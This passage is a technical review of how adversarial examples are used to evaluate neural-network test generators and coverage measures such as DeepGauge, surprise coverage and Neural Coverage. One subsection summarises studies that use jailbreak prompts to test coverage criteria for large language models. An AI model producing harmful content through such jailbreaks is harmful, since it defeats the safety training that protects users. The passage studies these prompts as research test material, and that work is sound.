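| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, first network | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
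| SVHN, second network | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| SVHN, third network | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD had the higher rate on seven of the eight networks and made far smaller changes on all eight. DeepHunter had the higher rate only on VGG-16, where its changes were about 100 times as large as PGD's. Yan and colleagues write that they applied DeepHunter's default limit to both methods, but PGD's average distances are exactly 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031 elsewhere, so it seems to have had its own fixed limit for each dataset. With a larger limit, PGD might well have had the higher rate on VGG-16 too.

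The distances are somewhat unfair to DeepHunter. Moving a white digit one pixel to the side turns some black pixels at its edge white, which makes the L∞ distance as large as it can be even though the digit looks the same. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that L∞ is not ideal here and attribute DeepHunter's large distances to such movements. PGD cannot shift or rotate an image within a small L∞ budget. Because the two methods search different sets of inputs, the table can show that PGD is better at causing failures but not that it finds the failures DeepHunter finds.

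Yan and colleagues also tested whether the failures PGD finds depend on coverage. When they added PGD's images to a test suite ten at a time, most coverage measures rose quickly and then levelled off. When they modified the attack to keep the change in coverage small, it still succeeded almost every time on all the networks. A tester who keeps only the inputs that raise coverage would discard such failures.

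### Adding coverage to an attack

DeepHunter and PGD differ in so many ways that their results cannot show how much the coverage aim contributes. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) isolated it by building it into the attacks. For Carlini-Wagner, the quantity to minimise becomes

||δ|| + c · f(x + δ) + λ · Σ D(outₗ(x + δ), U).

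The first two terms are the original attack. In the third, outₗ is the outputs of the neurons in layer l, U is a uniform distribution, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is smallest when all neurons in the layer have the same output. Minimising it tends to activate idle neurons. The weight λ sets how much coverage matters, and λ = 0 gives the original attack. The same term was added to PGD.

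They ran both attacks on six classifiers and two networks that predict steering angles. They varied λ between 0 and 100,000, along with other settings, to produce 2,095 test suites. Each suite had 100 images, so differences in suite size cannot explain the results. With a threshold of 0.2, the extra term raised neuron coverage by an average of 17% of its original value.

The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% at λ = 0 to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. Harel-Canada and colleagues also calculated 64 correlations between coverage and success, one for each combination of network, attack and coverage threshold. Only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more). Of the others, 21 were positive, 33 negative and eight unavailable. Both strong correlations came from a single MNIST network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the same network had slightly negative correlations under PGD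 at the same thresholds.

They conclude that raising coverage is likely to harm defect detection. The fall from 65% to 35% is better evidence for this than the correlations, most of which are weak. But they measure defect detection by the attack's success rate, and an optimiser usually does worse on one aim when it is given a second. The rate would probably have fallen with almost any additional aim, including a valuable one. Pei and colleagues had seen the same thing on a smaller scale, when DeepXplore found fewer disagreements once it also tried to activate new neurons.

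Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore measured two further properties. One was how natural the images looked, which they judged with two automatic metrics from image-generation research. The Fréchet Inception Distance, one of these metrics, compares the features that a separate network extracts from the generated images and from the originals. Only one of 64 correlations strongly favoured coverage, and 44 went against it.

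The other property was bias across classes, measured as the entropy of the labels that the network assigned to a test suite, divided by the logarithm of the number of classes. A suite whose predictions are spread evenly scores 1. Three of 64 correlations were strongly positive and 21 were negative. A follow-up experiment suggests a reason. They took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and changed them to raise neuron coverage by about 40%. Afterwards the network labelled 45% of the images as 8. Images of 8 already activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so making an image look more like an 8 to the network is an easy way to raise coverage.

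### Diversity as a separate aim

Defenders of test generators can reply that the generators were never meant to find the most failures. Kim and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, a single test that exposes a fault typically has lower coverage than a broad suite in which every test passes, yet nobody considers the broad suite useless. They add that focusing on adversarial examples may leave a network exposed to failures on difficult but ordinary inputs. An attack can find thousands of failures in one small region, whereas a generator that aims for diversity might find fewer failures but reveal more faults.

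The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that generators produce diverse tests. The experiment with the digit 8 is evidence against this, at least for neuron coverage, because higher coverage went with less varied predictions. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that coverage measures do not correlate with the diversity of sets of natural images or with the number of faults, estimated by grouping similar failures. Geometric diversity, which uses only features of the images and not the network's internals, did much better at revealing faults. So diversity may well be worth pursuing, but the coverage measures that guide most generators seem to be a poor way to get it.

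Comparing test generators by the adversarial examples they find cannot establish which is better, because the score does not measure how diverse those examples are. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, calls for future comparisons to use more varied measures. One of the studies it describes already scores generators by the number of errors, their diversity and the naturalness of the inputs.

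### Retraining as a separate aim

Another reply is that tests are useful because they help to improve the network. *RobOT* argues that neural networks differ from ordinary software in this respect. When a test exposes a bug in a program, it needs no further justification, because a programmer can fix the bug. With a network, nobody can tell whether a failing test is useful until someone has retrained the network with it.

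Yan and colleagues tested whether retraining a network on images that raise coverage makes it more robust. In each of ten steps, they added the 250 images that raised coverage most to the training data and retrained the network. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their measures of robustness improved steadily. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), an extended replication that also included the FGSM attack, confirmed that a network's quality does not rise consistently with coverage.

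They then compared retraining on coverage-guided tests with adversarial training, which trains the network on examples that PGD generates against it throughout training. The difference was clearest for the three SVHN networks. After coverage-guided retraining, these networks were 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate on coverage-guided tests and 2 to 4 points more accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy under PGD was at most 1.1%. After adversarial training, their accuracy under PGD was between 45% and 51%, while their accuracy on coverage-guided tests and ordinary images fell by about 4 to 6 points.

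Each kind of retraining thus did best on its own kind of test, and scoring the two by resistance to PGD would favor adversarial training. Scoring them by ordinary accuracy on SVHN would favor the coverage-guided tests, which is probably the best result for test generators in these experiments. It did not hold on CIFAR-10, where coverage-guided retraining reduced ResNet-20's ordinary accuracy by 16 points and left VGG-16's at 10%, no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues blame the very large changes in DeepHunter's images, which made training difficult.

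The SVHN gains may also have little to do with coverage, because training on changed images can help however the tester selects them. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, separated the effect of coverage from the effect of training on changed images. They tested a network that finds people in pictures of crowds, and counted a changed image as a bug if the network's precision dropped to 60% or less of its value on the original (30% or less in a stricter version). They retrained some networks with all such bugs and others with only those that also raised coverage.

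The coverage condition made no useful difference. When the bugs came from brightness changes, shifts and similar edits, precision on adversarial images improved by an average of 60.3% with the condition and 63.5% without it. When the bugs came from an attack, the figures were 63.5% and 67.2%. Some of the improvement may be due to additional data, because the bugs came from 5,000 images that were not in the original network's training data, and Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not retrain a network on the same number of new, randomly chosen images for comparison.

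*RobOT* includes a more successful attempt to design tests for retraining, and it drops coverage altogether. For a test x′, it estimates how much further the loss L could still rise within the perturbation budget:

c(x′) = max over x within the budget of (x − x′) · ∇L(x′).

A value near zero means that x′ is close to the worst input in its neighbourhood. The generator, FOL-Fuzz, looks for tests with either very small or increasing values, so that the network learns from both strong and weaker adversarial examples. The experiment compared FOL-Fuzz with ADAPT, a coverage-guided generator, by running both for the same time on four datasets and retraining on the resulting tests. Robustness was measured as accuracy on images attacked with FGSM and PGD.

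| Running time | Adversarial examples, FOL-Fuzz | Adversarial examples, ADAPT | Gain in robustness, FOL-Fuzz | Gain in robustness, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,313 | 4,480 | 29.3% | 16.0% |
| 10 minutes | 6,712 | 9,026 | 38.6% | 24.3% |
| 20 minutes | 13,667 | 17,864 | 51.1% | 34.2% |

These are averages, but in all twelve comparisons, across every dataset and running time, ADAPT found more adversarial examples while FOL-Fuzz improved robustness more. Anyone who wanted tests for retraining would have chosen the wrong generator each time if they had relied on the count. ADAPT tended to produce many tests around the same seed, and not all of them made the network more robust.

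This is strong evidence against scoring generators by the count, but weaker evidence that FOL-Fuzz is the better generator. FOL-Fuzz selects tests by the gradient of the loss, which FGSM and PGD also follow, so the examples used for evaluation resembled those FOL-Fuzz had supplied for retraining. When networks trained on attack examples were tested on the output of DeepXplore, DLFuzz and ADAPT instead, their robustness was on average 19% to 26% lower. Retraining is a better measure than a count only if the retrained networks are tested on a kind of failure that none of the competing methods produces, such as errors on newly collected images.

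## Scoring a coverage measure by its response to adversarial examples

Researchers also use adversarial examples to judge coverage measures. Many test generators keep a new input only if it raises coverage, so the quality of the measure limits the quality of the generator. The usual method follows Ma and colleagues, who added adversarial examples to an ordinary test suite and checked whether coverage rose.

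### Adding 10,000 adversarial images

In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues proposed three further measures besides k-multisection and boundary coverage:

- *Upper-boundary coverage*, which they call strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the regions above each neuron's highest training output.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
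- *Top-k patterns* is the number of different combinations of these most active neurons that the test suite produces.

On MNIST, they compared the coverage of the 10,000 test images with that of suites of 20,000, which also contained the output of one attack: FGSM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner or the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. For the network LeNet-4, two of the attacks gave these results:

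| Measure | Test images only | With JSMA images added | With Carlini-Wagner images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Upper-boundary coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

On ImageNet the boundary measures rose even more steeply. Adding BIM images to 5,000 test images raised the boundary coverage of ResNet-50, a large network, from 4.1% to 11.5%. Ma and colleagues concluded that raising their measures could improve fault detection to some extent, though they warned that higher coverage need not mean new defects. Neuron coverage, by comparison, was almost the same with and without the adversarial images, which they considered a weakness of that measure.

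One row of the table fits their conclusion badly. Upper-boundary coverage doubled with the JSMA images but did not change with the Carlini-Wagner images, although both attacks are designed to make the network fail. Ma and colleagues attribute the weaker response to Carlini-Wagner to its smaller changes, which disturb the neurons less. If they are right, the measure depends more on how far an attack disturbs the network than on whether the network gets the answer wrong.

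### Twice as many images

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, raise the more basic objection that the suite had doubled in size and that adding tests of any kind may raise coverage.

A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. If a neuron's outputs fall evenly and independently into k sections, n images will on average cover a share of

1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

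With k = 10,000, that is 63% for 10,000 images and 86% for 20,000. Real outputs bunch together, so real coverage is lower. But a second batch of images will still reach some sections that the first missed by chance, even if both are of the same kind.

The size effect is clearest in DeepGauge's figures for top-k patterns. On ResNet-50, the 5,000 test images produced 4,999 patterns, so almost every image had a different pattern. Adding 5,000 FGSM images raised the number to 9,998. Almost any 5,000 new images would have raised it about as much, because on a network of this size the measure is little more than a count of the tests.

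Chen and colleagues made the missing comparison between adversarial and ordinary test images on ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 network. They began with 5,000 randomly chosen test images, which had a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 Carlini-Wagner adversarial images raised it to 63.83%. Adding the other 5,000 test images instead raised it to 64.50%.

This preliminary check used one network, one attack and one random split, and a difference of 0.67 points is too small to establish that ordinary images raise coverage more. It still undermines the original inference, because anyone who had added only the adversarial images would have seen coverage rise by 5.3 points and might have attributed the rise to the failures. Adding tests cannot lower a measure that counts covered regions, so some rise was likely whatever the new images were.

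### Suites of equal size

In their main study, Chen and colleagues kept the number of tests fixed. They used nine pairs of dataset and network: six image classifiers, two networks that predict steering angles, and a speech recogniser. For each pair, they generated as many adversarial inputs as there were test inputs. They drew 500 suites for each attack and suite size, mixing test and adversarial inputs in random proportions.

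If adversarial examples raise coverage, test suites with a larger share of them should have higher coverage. Chen and colleagues measured this relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if coverage always rises with the share, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent trend. They call a correlation moderate from 0.4 and strong from 0.7. They tried suites of 100, 500 and 1,000 inputs and found that size made little difference to the results.

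Five of the seven measures were structural, meaning they count neurons or parts of a neuron's range: neuron coverage, top-k neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and upper-boundary coverage. The other two were versions of surprise coverage. The likelihood-based version defines surprise as how improbable a test's neuron outputs are, given the outputs for training inputs of the class the network predicts. The distance-based version measures how far the outputs are from those of the nearest training input of that class, taking into account how close the other classes are.

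The structural measures did poorly. Across 29 combinations of network and attack, k-multisection coverage had at least a moderate positive correlation in only one, a weak positive correlation in six, a negative correlation in 13, and no significant correlation in nine. Upper-boundary coverage was the best of the five measures, with at least a moderate positive correlation in five combinations. Sign-sign coverage takes too long to compute for a study of this scale, so Chen and colleagues tested it separately with 200 suites on one CIFAR-10 network, where its correlation was −0.54.

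Surprise coverage did better, but its results varied by version and network. The likelihood-based version had at least a moderate positive correlation on five of the nine networks, and its correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 for every attack on the MNIST network. The distance-based version had at least a moderate positive correlation on only two networks. Its correlations were between −0.69 and −0.74 on a network for CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

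Chen and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. On some networks, the adversarial inputs were clearly more surprising than the ordinary ones, but all to about the same degree, so they fell into a few buckets and added little coverage. On others, mostly those trained on the harder datasets, adversarial and ordinary inputs were about equally surprising. Both versions of surprise depend on the class the network predicts, and these networks misclassified about 30% of ordinary images.

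The good results for surprise coverage also depend on the upper limit the tester chooses, above which an input counts as irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues first set it at the highest surprise of any test input, which excluded nothing. On four of the networks, they then lowered it to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of inputs. With FGSM, the correlation for likelihood-based surprise coverage fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on the MNIST network and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. The adversarial inputs had probably gained most of their coverage in the highest buckets, which the new limit removed. There is no accepted rule for setting the limit, so a researcher could make the measure look excellent or useless on the same tests.

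### Different attacks, different verdicts

The choice of attack mattered about as much as the choice of measure. The correlations below are for ResNet-20 and Dave, one of the two steering networks. The patch attack on Dave covers random parts of the camera image, and the light attack randomly changes its brightness.

| Network and attack | k-multisection | Boundary | Upper-boundary | Surprise (likelihood) |
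|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, FGSM | −0.33 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20, Carlini-Wagner | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-20, BIM | −0.49 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-20, JSMA | −0.62 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Dave, patch | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Dave, light | −0.43 | −0.67 | −0.65 | 0.96 |

Boundary coverage would have looked like a good measure for ResNet-20 if tested only with FGSM, but worthless if tested with any of the other three attacks, probably because FGSM makes larger changes to the inputs. On Dave, even the sign of the response differs between the two attacks. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against evaluating a measure with only FGSM or only simple datasets.

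Keeping the suites equal in size removes one source of error, but the correlations still assume that coverage should keep rising until a suite consists entirely of adversarial examples, which is doubtful for a measure of breadth. Suppose a network has 100 regions to cover. Ordinary images reach only the first 50, adversarial images reach only the other 50, and each image lands in one of its 50 regions at random. A suite of 100 ordinary images will cover about 43 regions, as will a suite of 100 adversarial ones, but a suite with 50 of each will cover about 64. This measure responds strongly to adversarial examples, yet its rank correlation with their share would be about zero because coverage first rises and then falls.

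A pattern of this kind might explain some of the near-zero correlations, but not the strongly negative ones. On the second steering network, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of −0.99 with both attacks, so replacing ordinary images with adversarial ones almost always lowered coverage. This is probably because the altered images were less varied than the ones they replaced.

### Neural Coverage and its assumed rankings

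Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, wanted to show that their new measure, Neural Coverage, was better than the existing ones. They judged coverage measures against predetermined rankings of test suites, the practice Kim and colleagues object to.

Neural Coverage takes a whole layer as its unit instead of a single neuron. For each layer, it adds up the absolute covariances between all pairs of neuron outputs and divides by the square of the number of neurons. The score for the network is the sum over all layers:

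NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where mₗ is the number of neurons in layer l and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. The score is high if the tests make the outputs vary widely, separately or together. The tester has no threshold or number of sections to choose. That is a real advantage, since Yuan and colleagues found that most other measures gave very different results under different settings.

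They made two assumptions about how well suites reveal faults. First, a suite of adversarial examples must score higher than the ordinary test set. Second, the test set must score higher than 1,000 test images perturbed by an attack that left the network's predictions unchanged. They reasoned that the perturbed images cause no new errors and that the test set is ten times as large. The perturbed images still had to score above zero, because they show a variety of objects.

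They tested both assumptions on three CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. They made the adversarial suites from training images so that any additional coverage would have to come from the perturbations, not from objects new to the network. The figures below are for ResNet-50 and show the coverage each suite adds to that of the training data.

| Measure | Test set | Adversarial, Carlini-Wagner | Adversarial, PGD | Same prediction, Carlini-Wagner | Same prediction, PGD |
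|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 0% | 3.94% | 13.83% | 3.33% | 0% |
| Upper-boundary | 0% | 2.73% | 23.22% | 2.30% | 0% |
| Surprise (distance), buckets | 146 | 336 | 785 | 0 | 463 |
| Neural Coverage | 1.0 | 2.4 | 22.9 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Neural Coverage, distance-based surprise coverage and the two boundary measures ranked both adversarial suites above the test set on all three networks. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage ranked the suites below the test set. Of the first four measures, only Neural Coverage also gave the perturbed images a score between zero and the test set's score in all six combinations of network and attack. Distance-based surprise coverage did so in one combination, and the two boundary measures did so in none.

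Yuan and colleagues conclude that the boundary and surprise measures respond to the unusual appearance of perturbed images, whether or not the network misclassifies them. The boundary figures for the Carlini-Wagner attack support this conclusion well. The 1,000 images that the network classified as before added 3.33% coverage, almost as much as the 3.94% added by the full adversarial suite. This may be the study's most useful finding, and it does not depend on either assumed ranking. It also fits the DeepGauge results, in which upper-boundary coverage rose with one attack and stayed flat with another.

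The evidence that Neural Coverage itself tracks faults is weaker, partly because suite size may again affect the result. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If Yuan and colleagues attacked every training image, the adversarial suites were about five times as large as the test set. The size difference probably does not explain the first result, because PGD examples made from test images gave the same ranking.

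In the second comparison, the test set is by design ten times larger than the perturbed set. Neural Coverage pools new outputs with earlier ones before it computes the covariances. If the pool starts with the 50,000 training images, 1,000 perturbed images make up only 2% of it, whereas 10,000 test images make up 17%. The perturbed images therefore have much less influence on the score, however unusual they are. Comparing the 1,000 perturbed images with the same images before perturbation would have been more informative.

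However, Neural Coverage depends on more than the number of tests. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues added random noise to 100 test images to make two suites, one as large as the test set and one ten times as large. They assumed that the test set should score highest because it is the most diverse, followed by the larger noisy suite and then the smaller one. On ResNet-50 with CIFAR-10, Neural Coverage produced the expected order, with scores of 1.03, 0.47 and 0.05. Most of the other measures scored the largest suite highest, so Yuan and colleagues infer that these measures respond to quantity instead of diversity.

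That inference does not hold for every measure. With k = 10, k-multisection coverage was 8.89% for the test set, 40.01% for the noisy suite of the same size and 40.50% for the noisy suite ten times as large. Using ten times as many tests made almost no difference here, so the increase must have come from the noise.

### What Neural Coverage measures

Kim and colleagues criticise both the measure and the assumed rankings. Their first complaint about the measure is that it can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, if two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although no tests were removed.

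Yuan and colleagues foresaw this, so they update the score only when it rises, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the recorded variance starts at 25 and rises to 62.5. If they come last, it stays at 100. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test images 20 times for each of several networks. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences of this size matter when two suites score almost the same, but they are unlikely to explain the more than tenfold gap between the test set and the PGD suites on all three networks.

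They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total Neural Coverage score in every case they examined. The network chooses its label from the values in that layer, and PGD pushes those values towards a wrong answer. Neural Coverage may therefore give PGD images high scores mainly because their final values are extreme. If so, its success in the first comparison was nearly automatic and shows little about how thoroughly a suite exercises the rest of the network.

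### Coverage and fault-finding power

Since a suite can expose failures and still have low coverage, Kim and colleagues see no reason why an adversarial suite must score above the ordinary test set. On this view, neither neuron coverage's higher ranking of the test set nor its lack of response to adversarial images in the DeepGauge experiments was a defect.

This is a good argument against the assumed rankings, but coverage measures still have to relate to faults in some way. Kim and colleagues themselves write that the main purpose of a coverage measure is to make sure that a test set can detect most faults. A measure with no connection to faults would fail at that, however well it captured breadth. Researchers should therefore test the connection on suites that someone might use in practice, which would contain ordinary, borderline and adversarial inputs.

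Kim and colleagues ran an experiment to challenge the second assumed ranking, in which the test set must beat the perturbed images. They argue that perturbed images are useful even when the network still classifies them correctly, because they lie closer to the border between two classes, where a later version of the network might go wrong. They created 101 mutants for CIFAR-10 with DeepCrime, a tool that imitates common developer mistakes. The ordinary test set killed 44 of them and a set of perturbed images with unchanged predictions killed 46, which they say directly contradicts the ranking.

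A lead of two mutants out of 101 is weak evidence that the perturbed set is better than the test set. The evidence is strongest if the perturbed set killed the same 44 mutants as the test set and two more. Even then, if the two sets were equally good, each of the two extra mutants would have been as likely to be killed by one set as by the other, and the perturbed set would have killed both one time in four. If the sets had fewer mutants in common, a lead of two would be even weaker evidence.

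Kim and colleagues also seem to have used a perturbed set of the wrong size. Yuan and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images, and one of their two reasons for ranking the test set higher was that it was ten times larger. Kim and colleagues describe theirs as the original test set with perturbations applied, which suggests that they perturbed all 10,000 images. If so, they tested a different claim from Yuan and colleagues'. A set of 1,000 perturbed images might well have killed fewer mutants than the full test set simply because it contained fewer tests.

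The experiment does support a narrower point, that the absence of mispredictions is a poor reason to assume a test suite is weak. The perturbed images caused no new errors in the original network but killed about as many mutants as the ordinary images did.

Kim and colleagues also challenge the ranking by diversity. They grouped the CIFAR-10 test images into 100 clusters by the neuron activity they caused, picked one image from each cluster, and made noisy copies. They then compared the neuron activity for these copies with that for the full test set, using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. The statistic was 0.00008 for these copies and 0.011 for copies of 100 images from a single cluster. Choosing the 100 images at random worked about as well as choosing one per cluster. By this measure, noisy copies of 100 images can closely resemble the full test set. However,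 the comparison uses average activity, and two suites can have the same average even if one contains many more distinct cases.

Yuan and colleagues also used Neural Coverage and other measures to guide a test generator. They started from 1,000 test images and ran the generator for 10,000 rounds or six hours with each measure. Images generated with Neural Coverage made ResNet-50 fail at a higher rate than images generated with any other measure or by random changes. This experiment is better evidence that Neural Coverage is useful than the other half of the study, because it doesn't assume a ranking of suites, but it still counts failures rather than faults.

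Kim and colleagues propose ranking test suites by inclusion, because a suite that contains all of another's tests cannot reveal fewer faults. Researchers can therefore build a series of growing suites, each containing the last, and record how sensitively each coverage measure rises. Kim and colleagues also recommend checking the measures against planted faults or, preferably, real ones.

The DeepGauge experiment was in effect a series of this kind with two steps, 10,000 images and then 20,000. Other such series would share its weakness, which is that coverage rises whatever tests are added. Researchers would need to run a second series in which they add the same number of ordinary images, as Chen and colleagues did, and to count separately the faults that each addition reveals.

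### Language models and jailbreak prompts

Researchers have applied the same method to large language models, which generate text instead of choosing a label. They replace adversarial examples with jailbreak prompts, which are worded to make a model produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats the resulting behaviour as a fault, by analogy with adversarial examples in image classifiers.

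They started with a suite of 1,500 ordinary questions and added 500 prompts of one kind at a time: paraphrases of questions already in the suite, plainly harmful requests that models tend to refuse, or jailbreak versions of such requests. They also built suites that stayed at 1,500 by replacing 500 ordinary questions with the new prompts. In their view, a good measure should barely respond to paraphrases but rise markedly with jailbreak prompts.

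Adding jailbreak prompts raised all five measures tested on four models. Neuron coverage and top-k neuron coverage were judged the most reliable because they rose much less with paraphrases and behaved consistently across models. When the jailbreak prompts replaced ordinary questions instead, most of the gains were much smaller and some disappeared.

The size of the test set also affects the number of top-k patterns. In one of the two kinds of layer that Zhou and colleagues examined, that number rose by about a third when 500 prompts were added to the original 1,500, as it would if every prompt had its own pattern, but it hardly changed when the number of prompts stayed the same. Neuron coverage in that kind of layer kept most of its gain even with the number of prompts fixed, so size cannot explain the whole response.

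The remaining response is less clearly related to failure. Coverage also rose in two of the four models, which had no safety training and so no trained refusal for a jailbreak prompt to overcome. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because jailbreak prompts often use unusual templates and instructions, or lead to more varied answers. Boundary coverage similarly rose for perturbed images that the network still classified as before.

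In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that measures based on individual neurons respond to any change in meaning, including changes between harmless prompts. They instead use a small sample of harmful prompts to extract the main directions in which the model's internal state varies, then measure how widely a test suite covers those directions, separately and in combination. In their experiments, these measures gave higher scores to suites of effective jailbreak prompts and were largely insensitive to harmless or repetitive prompts.

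Such a measure is more relevant to safety, but part of its success is built in, because Wei and colleagues derive it from harmful prompts and then judge it by whether it responds to harmful prompts. They anticipate the concern that it merely detects jailbreak prompts, and report that it also reflects how many categories of risk a suite includes. This is good evidence that it captures breadth within harmful requests. Researchers could test whether a measure responds to failures, or only to the subject and wording of the prompts, by comparing jailbreak prompts that succeed with an equal number of similarly worded ones that the same model refuses.

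## Whether the results carry over to ordinary errors

A bank that installs a digit reader cares mostly about the ordinary cheques the reader will misread. If a test generator or coverage measure does well on adversarial examples, the bank still needs a reason to expect it to do well on natural errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* points out that a coverage measure's response to adversarial inputs does not imply that it can detect faults with natural ones.

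### Adversarial examples everywhere, natural errors few

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that there is probably no such link. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, gives two reasons why coverage works for ordinary programs. First, inputs that run the same part of a program tend to pass or fail together, so a few tests per part are enough. In the leap-year program, all 306 remaining dates of 2100 fail, so any one of them exposes the fault. Second, covering every part makes the tester try unusual cases, where there may be rare errors.

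Coverage measures for neural networks divide the possible neuron outputs into regions and treat each region like a part of a program. But according to Li and colleagues, adversarial examples turn up in almost all of these regions. The regions are therefore too coarse to separate adversarial examples from correctly classified inputs, and one passing test in a region is little evidence that the network handles the other inputs there correctly.

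A theorem from the University of Maryland makes the first step plausible. Given a random image from a class, any classifier will probably either get it wrong or give a different label to some other image within a Euclidean distance ε of it, provided that the images of the class are not packed too densely. This condition can fail for very simple kinds of image, whose density grows with the number of pixels, but complex images may well meet it. The theorem concerns distances between images, so it does not show that adversarial examples fill the regions of any particular coverage measure.

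The same regions are too fine for natural errors. Suppose a measure tracks ten neurons together and divides each neuron's range into ten sections. That makes 10 billion regions, and 10,000 test images can reach at most one in a million of them. If the network gets 100 of those images wrong, knowing which regions a test suite has reached is almost no help in estimating how many of the 100 the suite contains.

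This step is weaker for measures that consider each neuron separately. On LeNet-5, the MNIST test images reached 68.5% of the sections in Ma and colleagues' measure, so their coverage is not sparse. Still, 100 natural errors can reach at most 100 of a neuron's 1,000 sections, and correctly classified images will already have reached many of those.

Li and colleagues conclude that the fault-finding ability credited to high coverage more likely comes from the adversarial search. A generator that alters images in harmful directions will find failures near almost any starting image, whatever its coverage target, and coverage may rise just because the images have changed. Two later results fit this explanation well. Yan and colleagues' attack succeeded almost every time while keeping coverage nearly constant, and Harel-Canada and colleagues' attacks succeeded less often when they also had to raise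 coverage.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with natural inputs. They compared test sets of equal size containing different numbers of misclassified images and found no correlation between that number and coverage. They called this small experiment preliminary, and it appeared in a four-page paper in a conference track for new ideas. It could easily have missed a weak correlation, so the argument about coarse and fine regions is more convincing than the data.

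In their other paper, Li and colleagues think that because a network always gets some inputs wrong, testers should estimate how often it fails on data from the place where it will run. They choose which images to label using the network's last hidden layer, and need about half as many labels as random sampling does for the same precision. On ImageNet, 180 labelled images gave an accuracy estimate with a standard deviation of a little over 2 percentage points, compared with about 3.2 points for random sampling if the true accuracy is 75%. They also tried choosing images by their surprise, which did not help.

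Unlike a test generator, this method estimates a failure rate rather than looking for unknown faults. The bank could use it to estimate how many cheques will cause trouble, but a fault that affects one cheque in 100,000 would probably not appear in the sample.

### Both kinds of error side by side

It would be better to test the same coverage measures on both kinds of error, which neither of these papers does. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *NPC* while evaluating their own measure, neuron path coverage. For each input, they work backwards from the network's prediction to find the neurons in each layer that contributed most to it, which they call the critical decision path. When they switched off the neurons on these paths, the network's prediction almost always changed.

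They group the paths of the training images and merge each group into one typical path. They then compare a test's path with the typical paths for the class that the network predicts. In each layer, the similarity between two sets of neurons A and B is

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a test relies on neurons 1, 2 and 3 and the typical path contains neurons 2, 3 and 4, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Xie and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into 200 buckets and count how many a test suite reaches. A second version uses the distance between neuron outputs along the path.

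Their experiment covered five networks. For each one, they took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly and replaced between 1% and 10% of them with either natural errors or PGD adversarial examples. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

| Measure | With more natural errors | With more adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.5) | Rises | Does not always rise |
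| k-multisection coverage | Rises | Falls on three of the five networks |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | Hardly responds | Responds better |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood) | Mostly rises, but not on the SVHN network | Mostly rises, but not on the SVHN network |
| Boundary coverage | Erratic | Erratic |
| Neuron path coverage, both versions | Mostly rises | Mostly rises |

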